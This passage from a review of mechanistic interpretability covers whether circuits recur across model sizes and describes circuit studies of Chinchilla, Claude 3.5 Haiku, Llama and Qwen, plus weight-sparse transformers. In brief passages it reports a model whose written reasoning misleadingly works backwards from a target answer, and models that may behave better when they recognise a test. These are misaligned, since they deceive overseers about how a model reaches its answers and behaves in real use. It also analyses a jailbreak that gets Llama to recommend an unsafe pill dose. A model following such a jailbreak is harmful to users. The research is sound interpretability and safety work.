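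Neurons are not better for every purpose. Ameisen and colleagues set neurons' weak activations to zero and compared them with both kinds of transcoder, and the transcoders did substantially better on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. They still expect that graphs of plain neurons would be useful. The two comparisons measure different things in different models, and a unit that is easier for people to label may not respond to changes as the original model does.

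Some problems with attribution graphs don't come from transcoders, so neuron graphs have them too. If the analyst fixes the attention patterns, the graph still can't explain them, and the analyst still has to label neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Li and Subramani found neuron circuits that were specific to their tasks but shared few neurons from one example to the next, so a graph for one prompt may reveal little about which neurons matter on another.

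## Whether circuits found in small models recur in larger ones

Researchers have analysed a few large models directly, including Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but most published circuits come from much smaller ones, such as GPT-2 small. The value of this work for today's most capable models depends on how much of it also applies to them. In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits recur across networks, an idea known as the universality hypothesis.

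"The same circuit" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

| Claim | What it would mean for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Same components | A larger model also has heads that behave like name movers |
| Same role | Those heads also supply the answer in the larger model |
| Same algorithm | The larger model also detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name |
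| Prediction | An analyst who knows the small model's circuit can say which parts of the larger model matter, without searching again |

Comparing edges can't settle any of these claims, because heads in different models have no common numbering. Even within one model, Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that performed the same task.

### The same components

The best-documented recurring component is the induction head, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is A, the head attends to B and raises its logit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for heads that showed both behaviours on repeated random sequences, where memorised phrases could not help.

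Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, including a series of standard Anthropic models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. All the standard models with more than one layer developed induction heads at roughly the same stage of training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Later studies of open models had similar results. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the Pythia models they examined. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured induction behaviour in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found similar levels in all of them. The timing also seems to be stable across training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025)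 reports that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at similar points in every run of the tiny Pythia-14M.

There is strong evidence that induction heads recur in models of up to 13 billion parameters. But they are defined only by what they do, so two induction heads may work differently. In the small models that Olsson and colleagues took apart, an earlier head copies information about each token to the next position, and the induction head attends to a position where the copied information matches the current token. They also saw signs of another method in GPT-2, in which an earlier head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head attends to the position after it.

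A kind of component can also exist in both small and large models but be much more common in one. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic recorded which features were active on the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features across languages more often than a smaller, less capable model did, especially for languages with different alphabets. An analyst who had studied only the smaller model might describe separate English and Chinese circuits where the larger model has one shared circuit. The comparison relies on a separate transcoder for each model, and a transcoder that happened to split concepts by language would make its model look less multilingual. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

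### The same role

Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They measured it by how much lower the model's prediction error is at the 500th token of a passage than at the 50th. They graded their own evidence by the type of model:

| Claim | Small models without MLP blocks | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
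|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning comes from ablating heads in models with up to six layers. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the full-scale models, so they relied mainly on timing. In-context learning improved sharply in the same window in which induction heads formed, then stayed roughly constant. But the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, which makes the match in timing weaker evidence than it would be with more snapshots. They also changed the architecture so that a single layer could form induction heads, and one-layer models then acquired in-context learning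 that they otherwise lack. They rated this experiment as weak evidence for large models.

The final argument in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" is that every measurement looks alike in small and large models, so the mechanism is probably the same. The paper grades this argument "Analogy". It also gives the most plausible alternative, that larger models have enough spare heads to develop other mechanisms in the same window of training.

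Yin and Steinhardt tested the role of induction heads in larger models by ablation. Their few-shot prompts gave ten worked examples of a task, such as turning singular nouns into plurals, and then a new case to complete. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact description of the task, an idea from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). To find function-vector heads, researchers average a head's output over normal prompts for a task and insert the result into a prompt whose example answers have been shuffled. If this makes the right answer more likely, the head has supplied information about the task that the shuffled examples lack.

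Few heads ranked in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, and in seven of the 12 models none did. But the two scores are correlated, so ablating the top induction heads also removes some heads that partly act as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way reduced few-shot accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened as models grew. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two effects were similar, so an analyst who studied only that model would have overestimated the importance of induction heads in the larger ones.

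Olsson and colleagues measured something else, so this doesn't refute them. Using their measure, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. But a claim about "most in-context learning" on that measure doesn't extend to few-shot learning, which is what many people mean by in-context learning.

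The comparison also favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their effect on few-shot answers, but selected induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. They used different tasks for selection and testing, but heads chosen for their effect on one set of few-shot tasks will tend to affect answers on another. The labels also depend on the text used to assign them. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* describes heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, that look like induction heads on few-shot prompts but not on random repeated tokens.

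A head's role can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They studied models with up to 7 billion parameters. At that size, their results support the claim that induction heads exist, but not that they play the same role in few-shot learning as in smaller models.

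### The same algorithm

Two networks can solve the same task perfectly with different algorithms, even when their designs are almost identical. Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed this in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) with small transformers trained on modular (clock-face) addition. The networks place each number *a* on a circle, at an angle θₐ. Some then use what Zhong and colleagues call the Clock algorithm, which adds the two angles and gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to

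cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

This score is highest for the right answer. Other networks use the Pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint still reveals the sum, but the midpoint moves towards the centre as the two points move apart, so the score becomes

|cos((θₐ − θ_b)/2)| × cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c)

The extra factor is 1 when the two numbers are equal, about 0.71 when they are a quarter of a circle apart, and 0 when they are on opposite sides. A circle gives no answer for numbers on opposite sides, so the network combines several circles that space the numbers differently. An analyst can distinguish the two algorithms by checking whether the scores vary with the distance between the inputs, but not by measuring accuracy. Small changes to the network's design or its random starting weights could change which algorithm it learned.

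Chughtai, Chan and Nanda got a more mixed result in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained small networks on a broader family of tasks, which included modular addition and combining two reorderings of a set of objects. They concluded that one general algorithm described all the networks, but that the building blocks each network used (in modular addition, the different circles) depended on its random starting weights. An analyst who had studied one network could therefore expect to find the same general algorithm in another, but not necessarily the same building blocks.

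These networks are tiny and each learned a single task, so the results show that algorithms can differ but not how often they do in language models. The best evidence on how often comes from Tigges and colleagues, who followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training. They used four simple tasks: IOI, greater-than, subject-verb agreement, and choosing the pronoun that fits a name. They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion. They checked the algorithm only for IOI, in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion.

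For that check, they worked out the IOI circuit in Pythia-160m by hand and found three steps much like those in GPT-2 small: detecting the repeated name, steering the name movers, and raising the right name or lowering the wrong one. For each step, Tigges and colleagues calculated

share = effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step ÷ effect of ablating everything that could do the same work

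The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed fairly steady through training and were also high in the larger models. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is broadly the same across this range of sizes.

The components that carry out the algorithm were much less stable. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task. Pythia-160m's circuit has no duplicate token heads, but the circuits of larger models do. The counterparts of GPT-2 small's negative name movers help in Pythia because they mostly suppress the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components, and the correlation between model size and number of components ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

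A share just above 50% leaves almost half of a step's effect unexplained, so some of the larger models could also use a second method. The choice of tasks probably also makes the models look more alike. All but the smallest Pythia model ended up performing about equally well on them, so the larger ones had little need for a better algorithm. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks could show different trends and that their models all share one architecture and training setup.

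Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, kept size roughly constant and varied the other factors by comparing Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion on each token. Xu picked out groups of heads by where they attend, ablated each group and measured the change in accuracy. As a baseline, Xu ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table gives the most important group for each task and the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average for random heads in brackets where the baseline covers that group.

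| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous token heads: −82 | S-inhibition heads: −32 (−6.6) | Name movers: −18 (−0.5) |
| Greater-than | Heads that attend to the starting year: −69 (0.0) | Heads that attend to the starting year: −1 (0.0) | Previous token heads: −6 |
| Next item in a sequence | Heads that attend to the current item: −38 (−21.0) | Heads that attend to the current item: −81 (−57.5) | Previous token heads: −58 |
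| Which person lives in which city | No clear group at first: ablating the expected heads gave +37 | Previous token heads: −32 | Previous token heads: −38 |

Xu concludes that the search procedure works on every model but that analysts must find the circuit afresh each time. The IOI results support this, since a different group ranks first in each model. The evidence for other differences is weaker. The random sets for the sequence task in Pythia varied so much (a standard deviation of 29.5 points) that a drop of 38 points is unremarkable. Xu also says that no two of the 12 combinations share a main group at a similar effect size, but OLMo and OLMoE look quite similar on the question about cities.

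Even the IOI differences don't prove that the models use different algorithms. The most important groups in Xu's three models all lie on one path through the GPT-2 small circuit, so the models could share that path and have backups at different steps. Evidence from Pythia 1B partly supports this. Ablating five heads that attend like name movers raised accuracy by 7 points, which seems to conflict with the results of Tigges and colleagues. But ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, reversing the model's preference, so the late heads do matter.

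OLMoE fits this explanation less well, because ablating its previous token heads raised IOI accuracy by 26 points. However, Xu counts an answer as correct only if the right name outranks every other token, and OLMoE's top-ranked token is often not a name. The ablation may therefore have raised accuracy just by making names more likely in general.

The study has other weaknesses. Xu reports that GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher probability on only 57% of IOI prompts, while Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, so the prompts or the scoring must differ in some important way. The study also uses only one trained copy of each model, so random starting weights could account for some of the differences. The results are good evidence that the relative importance of components varies between models of about a billion active parameters, and weaker evidence about their algorithms.

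### Predicting a larger model's circuit

The most useful kind of recurrence would let an analyst find a circuit in a cheap model and use it to locate the circuit in an expensive one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with target models of up to 8 billion parameters. They score the importance of every attention head and MLP block in the small model, then convert these scores with a grid of learned weights, W:

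predicted scores for the large model = scores from the small model × W

For Llama-3 1B and 3B, W links 528 components in the smaller model to 700 in the larger one, so it has almost 370,000 entries. To train it, Shao and colleagues run the large model on corrupted prompts and restore each component towards its clean activation by an amount that depends on its predicted score. They adjust W to bring the output closer to the clean output while restoring as little as possible. The small model's circuit isn't enough by itself, because training W takes many interventions on the large model. The method saves work only if W also succeeds on tasks it wasn't trained on, so the most relevant test trains W on five tasks and applies it to a sixth.

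Shao and colleagues score a circuit by the share of the model's behaviour it recovers, averaged over circuits of different sizes. Circuits predicted for Llama-3 3B from the 1B model averaged 0.44 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.38 for a direct search of the larger model and 0.25 for an untrained W. Transfer's lead over the direct search may partly reflect how poorly that search did on several tasks. It scored 0.28 on IOI and about 0.25 on both arithmetic tasks, hardly better than an untrained W.

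The published comparison across model sizes uses a multiple-choice task. Shao and colleagues calculate recovery by dividing the transferred score by the score from direct search. Even an untrained W has a recovery of about 25% when the target is Llama-3 8B, so the last column subtracts the untrained score from both scores before dividing.

| Small model → large model | Untrained W | Transferred | Direct search | Published recovery | Recovery above untrained W |
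|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

In Qwen-2.5, transfer did little better than an untrained W. In Llama-3, the transferred score from the 1B model was about the same for both targets (0.48 and 0.51), while the direct search score more than doubled from the 3B to the 8B model. The apparent decline with size is therefore mostly due to direct search working much better on the 8B model, and the full recovery at 3B is partly due to direct search working badly there. The transferred scores are also the best of up to three training arrangements, measured on only 50 test prompts.

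Shao and colleagues ran four controls to check that the small model's circuit contributes something. Scrambling its scores before applying the trained W lowered the result on the multiple-choice task in Llama-3 3B from 0.48 to 0.27. Matching layers by their relative depth in the two models, without any training, did no better than a random W. These controls show that the trained W depends on the right inputs.

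Li and Subramani found that circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks are barely specific to their tasks. A map W trained on five tasks to predict a larger model's circuits from a small model's might therefore succeed on a sixth by selecting components that every task needs. Researchers could test this by training W with the same fixed input for every task, so that it had no information about the small model's circuits. If it did equally well on new tasks, the small model would have contributed nothing to the prediction.

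## What has been done on large and frontier models

Transferring a circuit from a small model still takes many interventions on the large one, so some researchers have analysed large models directly.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They used questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, on six topics where the model did especially well. Each prompt listed four answers, labelled A to D, and the model had to give a letter. They studied only how the model gets from the correct answer to its letter, not how it determines which answer is correct.

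This step is narrow, but the smaller models in the family couldn't do it. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26% when judged on the letters of the answers, about what guessing would give, and 32% when judged on their text. The 70-billion version scored 68% and 65%. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the smaller models fail because such questions are rare in the training data, not because the step is hard.

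They first calculated how much each component adds directly to the logit of the right letter, compared with its average contribution to the logits of the four answer letters. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLP blocks, 45 accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When they copied the activations of all 45 from a prompt with a different right answer, the model's output mostly followed that prompt.

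The 32 heads among the 45 fell roughly into four groups. "Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and raise its logit. "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, "uniform" heads attend about equally to all four, and "amplification" heads seem to strengthen information already there. In earlier layers, Lieberum and colleagues found "content gatherer" heads, which move information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. The correct letter heads use this information in their queries.

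The copying test supports only part of this account. It is a form of denoising, and Lieberum and colleagues point out that denoising finds a cross-section of a circuit, meaning a set of components that the answer passes through on its way to the output. The test would therefore succeed even if the account of the earlier stages were wrong. Lieberum and colleagues also had not validated every link in their diagram. When they patched components one at a time, the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and they had no satisfying explanation for this.

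They also tried to work out what information the correct letter heads use. For each head, they collected the query at the end of the prompt and the keys at the four letters, over 1,024 prompts. They split each query q and key k into its average and its deviation from that average (δ), so that the match between them became

q·k = q̄·k̄ + δq·k̄ + q̄·δk + δq·δk

Only the last term contained much information about which letter was right. Reducing the deviations to three dimensions kept about 65–80% of the variance. Attention calculated from these three dimensions changed the model's answer as effectively as the full version.

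The number of dimensions, three, partly reflects the number of answer options. The keys formed four clusters, one per letter, at the corners of a tetrahedron, and four points always fit in three dimensions once their average has been subtracted. Discarding everything else did no harm, which is more informative than the number of dimensions.

Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item", in which case they should work with any labels. Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction made no significant difference, but when random letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A to D, the compressed attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's prediction error). With the digits 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla did badly on those prompts anyway. Lieberum and colleagues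 concluded that the heads combine a fairly general signal for list position with something specific to the usual letters. They wrote the procedure as a short program, but warned that it leaves out details that would matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

The search therefore scaled to 70 billion parameters, but the explanation only partly held. An informal summary of *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* reports that nothing fundamentally broke at this size, though the infrastructure was a lot of trouble. Model size may not be why the explanation fell short, since researchers have also found that some heads in much smaller models don't match their published descriptions on other text.

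### The scope of the Claude 3.5 Haiku study

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku covered a much wider range of behaviour than one step of multiple-choice answering. Anthropic released the model in October 2024, and Lindsey and colleagues published their analysis in March 2025. They call it a frontier model but also Anthropic's "lightweight" production model, so it was probably not the company's most capable model even then.

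Besides the cases on rhyming, geography and hidden goals, Lindsey and colleagues examined arithmetic, refusals, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse) and false statements. In one case, the model was asked to name a paper by a real researcher and gave a wrong answer. The graph suggested that the model recognised the researcher's name and so mistakenly treated the question as one it could answer.

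In another case, the model's written reasoning was misleading. The model already had a target answer and worked backwards from it to invent an intermediate value that would lead there. The graph showed this, but the text looked like an ordinary calculation.

Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, though validation takes longer. Their most consistent finding was how complicated the computations were, even on simple prompts. They consider the remaining gaps "unacceptably large" for guaranteeing that a powerful model is safe, and they expect other methods to replace cross-layer transcoders in the long run.

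### Automatic grouping and labelling

Much of the work in those one to two hours is grouping features and deciding what each group does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this part in *ADAG* (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs). The method can work with different kinds of unit, but they used the models' own MLP neurons, so they didn't have to train a transcoder.

For each neuron in a graph, ADAG calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the likely next tokens. It groups neurons that are similar in both respects, so two neurons that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the answer should end up in different groups. A person still chooses the number of groups. One language model then writes candidate descriptions of each group, and another predicts the measurements from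 a description alone. The better the predictions correlate with the real measurements, the higher the description scores.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's for eight groups of neurons from the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The expert's descriptions of what activates a group scored 0.78 on average, and the language model's scored 0.77. For descriptions of how a group affects the output, the expert averaged 0.65 and the language model 0.81. The language model had an advantage, because Arora and colleagues used the best of its 20 attempts, chosen by the same score. People also made the eight groups, so the test doesn't cover ADAG's own grouping.

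They then ran the whole process on a set of questions about state capitals. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5% on the Dallas question. Setting the group labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas". Both results fit the two-step account that people had worked out by hand.

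The unmodified model probably gets one question wrong. The correct answer is Atlanta, but most ablations left "Georgia" ahead by about 63% to 34%. Ablating a group labelled "state name bias" put "Atlanta" ahead, 43.6% to 34.0%. Most published circuits explain successes, so an automatic search that can also find the cause of a mistake would be valuable.

Arora and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba with four times as many parameters, and found a cleaner circuit. One of its main groups was labelled "Sacramento S-capitals", but ablating it on the Dallas question cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1%, so the group does more than its label suggests. Arora and colleagues describe it as a broad group for capitals. An analyst who searched the labels for anything relevant to Texas could easily have missed it.

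Arithmetic was harder to explain. They traced 10,000 addition problems in Llama in about six hours on four GPUs, then examined 18 + 24 in detail. Many groups had sensible labels, such as "sums near 42", but zeroing or doubling any one group never changed the model's top answer. With "sums near 42" zeroed, the model still gave 42 a probability of 93.8%, no lower than after most other ablations. The model may add up evidence from many groups, so that no single group is essential. Testing that would require ablating several groups together.

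Arora and colleagues' most practical case was a jailbreak of Llama. In the prompt, a user in a rush has five pills left over, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. They traced about 150 variants of this prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups, and changed one group at a time on the original prompt. They generated 50 answers for each change and used a language model to judge which were harmful.

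| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful answers, group set to zero | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |
| Cautious medical hedging | 28 | 48% | 46% |

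The unmodified model gave harmful answers 28% of the time. The first two groups are the best evidence that ADAG found something relevant, because zeroing and doubling them had large effects in opposite directions. The first responds to the word "pills" and the second to "ridiculous", the user's word for the model's earlier advice. Across the prompt variants, both groups' activity also correlated with how often the jailbreak worked.

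The labels of other neuron groups are less convincing. If the label "unsafe pill advice framing" is right, zeroing that group should make the model safer, but it doubled harmful answers. Zeroing "medication safety deflection" eliminated them. For "cautious medical hedging", both changes made harmful answers more common, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. A developer could use these results to choose neurons to intervene on, but should base the choice on their measured effects rather than their labels.

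### Obstacles in current systems

Long chains of reasoning greatly increase the work. An attribution graph explains one token, but a model may write thousands before it answers. At one hour per graph, an analyst would need 5,000 hours to cover 5,000 tokens, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Tools like ADAG reduce the labour, but someone still has to connect the graphs. The model reads its own earlier text as input, so a graph for the final answer may trace the answer to a sentence in the reasoning without explaining why the model wrote that sentence.

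Analysts could instead trace only the tokens where the model's answer seems to be determined. That is sensible when they know where to look, but the answer could be fixed well before the model writes anything that looks like a decision. The case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer shows why the visible steps may be a poor guide to which tokens to trace.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router picks a few of many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. The analyst has to explain this choice too. If the analyst holds the router's choice fixed, as attribution graphs do with attention patterns, the graph can't show why the model used those experts. An intervention could also make the router choose experts that aren't in the graph. Circuit analysis is still possible, and Xu's comparison of three models included a mixture-of-experts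 model. But Xu ablated attention heads and didn't address what the router does.

When a model uses tools, part of the computation happens outside the network. For example, the model may send a search query, receive a web page and then write its answer. A circuit can help explain why the model sent the query or how it used the page, but the analyst has to trace these separately and account for what the search engine did in between. Tool results can also contain unusual text such as error logs, which transcoders may reconstruct badly.

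Transcoders are expensive partly because analysts have to train one for each model. The cross-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues also grow quickly with depth, because each feature can write to its own layer and every later one. With the same number of features at each of L layers, the average feature has

(L + 1) / 2

sets of output weights, while a feature in an ordinary transcoder has one. That is 9.5 for an 18-layer model and 40.5 for a model with 80 layers, like Chinchilla. Tracing neurons avoids this cost, but gives up the transcoder features that Ameisen and colleagues found easier to interpret.

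Outside researchers can't repeat Anthropic's interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku because its weights are closed, so they test the methods on open models such as Llama and Qwen. ADAG's results suggest that some findings carry over to open models, at least on the much-studied Dallas question. Outside researchers have no comparable way to check claims about a behaviour that appears only in a closed model.

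### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Chinchilla study, leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind that has largely responded to these difficulties by changing its goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in late 2025, describes a shift over the previous year away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team recommends that researchers test their work on a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, and try the simplest methods first. These include prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, training a probe and steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations). The team thinks more complex methods are worth developing only if these fail.

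In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's evaluation awareness, meaning its recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. Nanda reports that simple steering worked better than complex methods in this case.

That work applies interpretability to a more recent model, but its evidence comes from steering, not from a circuit. Steering can show that a direction in the model's activations affects its behaviour, which may be all a developer needs to check how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Steering doesn't explain how the model recognises tests, so the developer would have to check separately whether the direction covers new kinds of test.

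Nanda's reasons go beyond this example. In the interviewer Robert Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead because he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His view deserves weight because he helped found the field and would have reason to hope otherwise. But it is a forecast about research, and no experiment has shown that large models can't be reverse-engineered.

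One reader, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, objected that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked others to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain how their theories would change the world before inventing them. The team's proposal partly answers this by allowing curiosity-driven projects, provided researchers limit their exploration time and then validate the results on a proxy task. A project that needs ten years of basic work before it helps with any such task would probably still be at a disadvantage.

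### Models trained to have simpler circuits

OpenAI has tried nearly the opposite approach, keeping the goal of full explanation but changing the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections for an analyst to follow.

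They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed performance level when everything else was replaced with its average activation. At equal performance, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary "dense" model that predicted code about equally well. Ablating the circuits severely damaged task performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

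In one task, the model must close text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in an early MLP block detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. This explanation covers individual weights, which makes it far more detailed than the usual account of an attention head.

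Gao and colleagues tested a second circuit by predicting when it would fail. The model must decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The complete sparse model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. The dense models may use a similar average, but they could also fail on long lists for other reasons.

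The detailed explanations cover only three of the 20 tasks, which Gao and colleagues chose because the circuits looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. For the quotation-mark task, the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections, and components omitted from the explanation add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace that circuit without prompts written for the task. On more complex tasks, many nodes also have several functions.

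*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, examined single weights in models of this kind. It reports that an automated method found explanations for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that matter most to the model's predictions, compared with 0–3% in dense models. The explanations also had to hold on new text. Most of the important weights remain unexplained even in the sparse models. The paper also reports that a large fraction of all the weights are explainable if zeros count as explained, but in a model where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, that would be true even if nobody understood any of the nonzero weights.

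Computing power is the main obstacle to using this approach on a frontier model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They conclude that their method can't feasibly produce an interpretable frontier model or fully explain an existing one. They hope instead to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and learn which patterns to look for in larger models. That plan depends on the same patterns appearing in both sparse and dense models.

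They also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP block. Training rewards matching the dense model's output even when the computation switches from one model to the other partway through. This makes it harder for the sparse model to reach the same answer by a completely different route, because the two models have to match at many intermediate points.

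Gao and colleagues tested the bridges on a dense model with only four layers. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one was correct. In a second task, changing a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. They picked both signals by hand. A signal found in the sparse model can therefore control the dense one, but this doesn't prove that the two models compute or use the signal in the same way.

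Gao and colleagues suggest saving computing power by training a bridged sparse model only on prompts about one important subject, such as deception or refusal. This could make the method practical for a much larger model. The developer would first need a set of prompts on which the model actually deceives or refuses, and the sparse model might not match the original on kinds of deception missing from that set.
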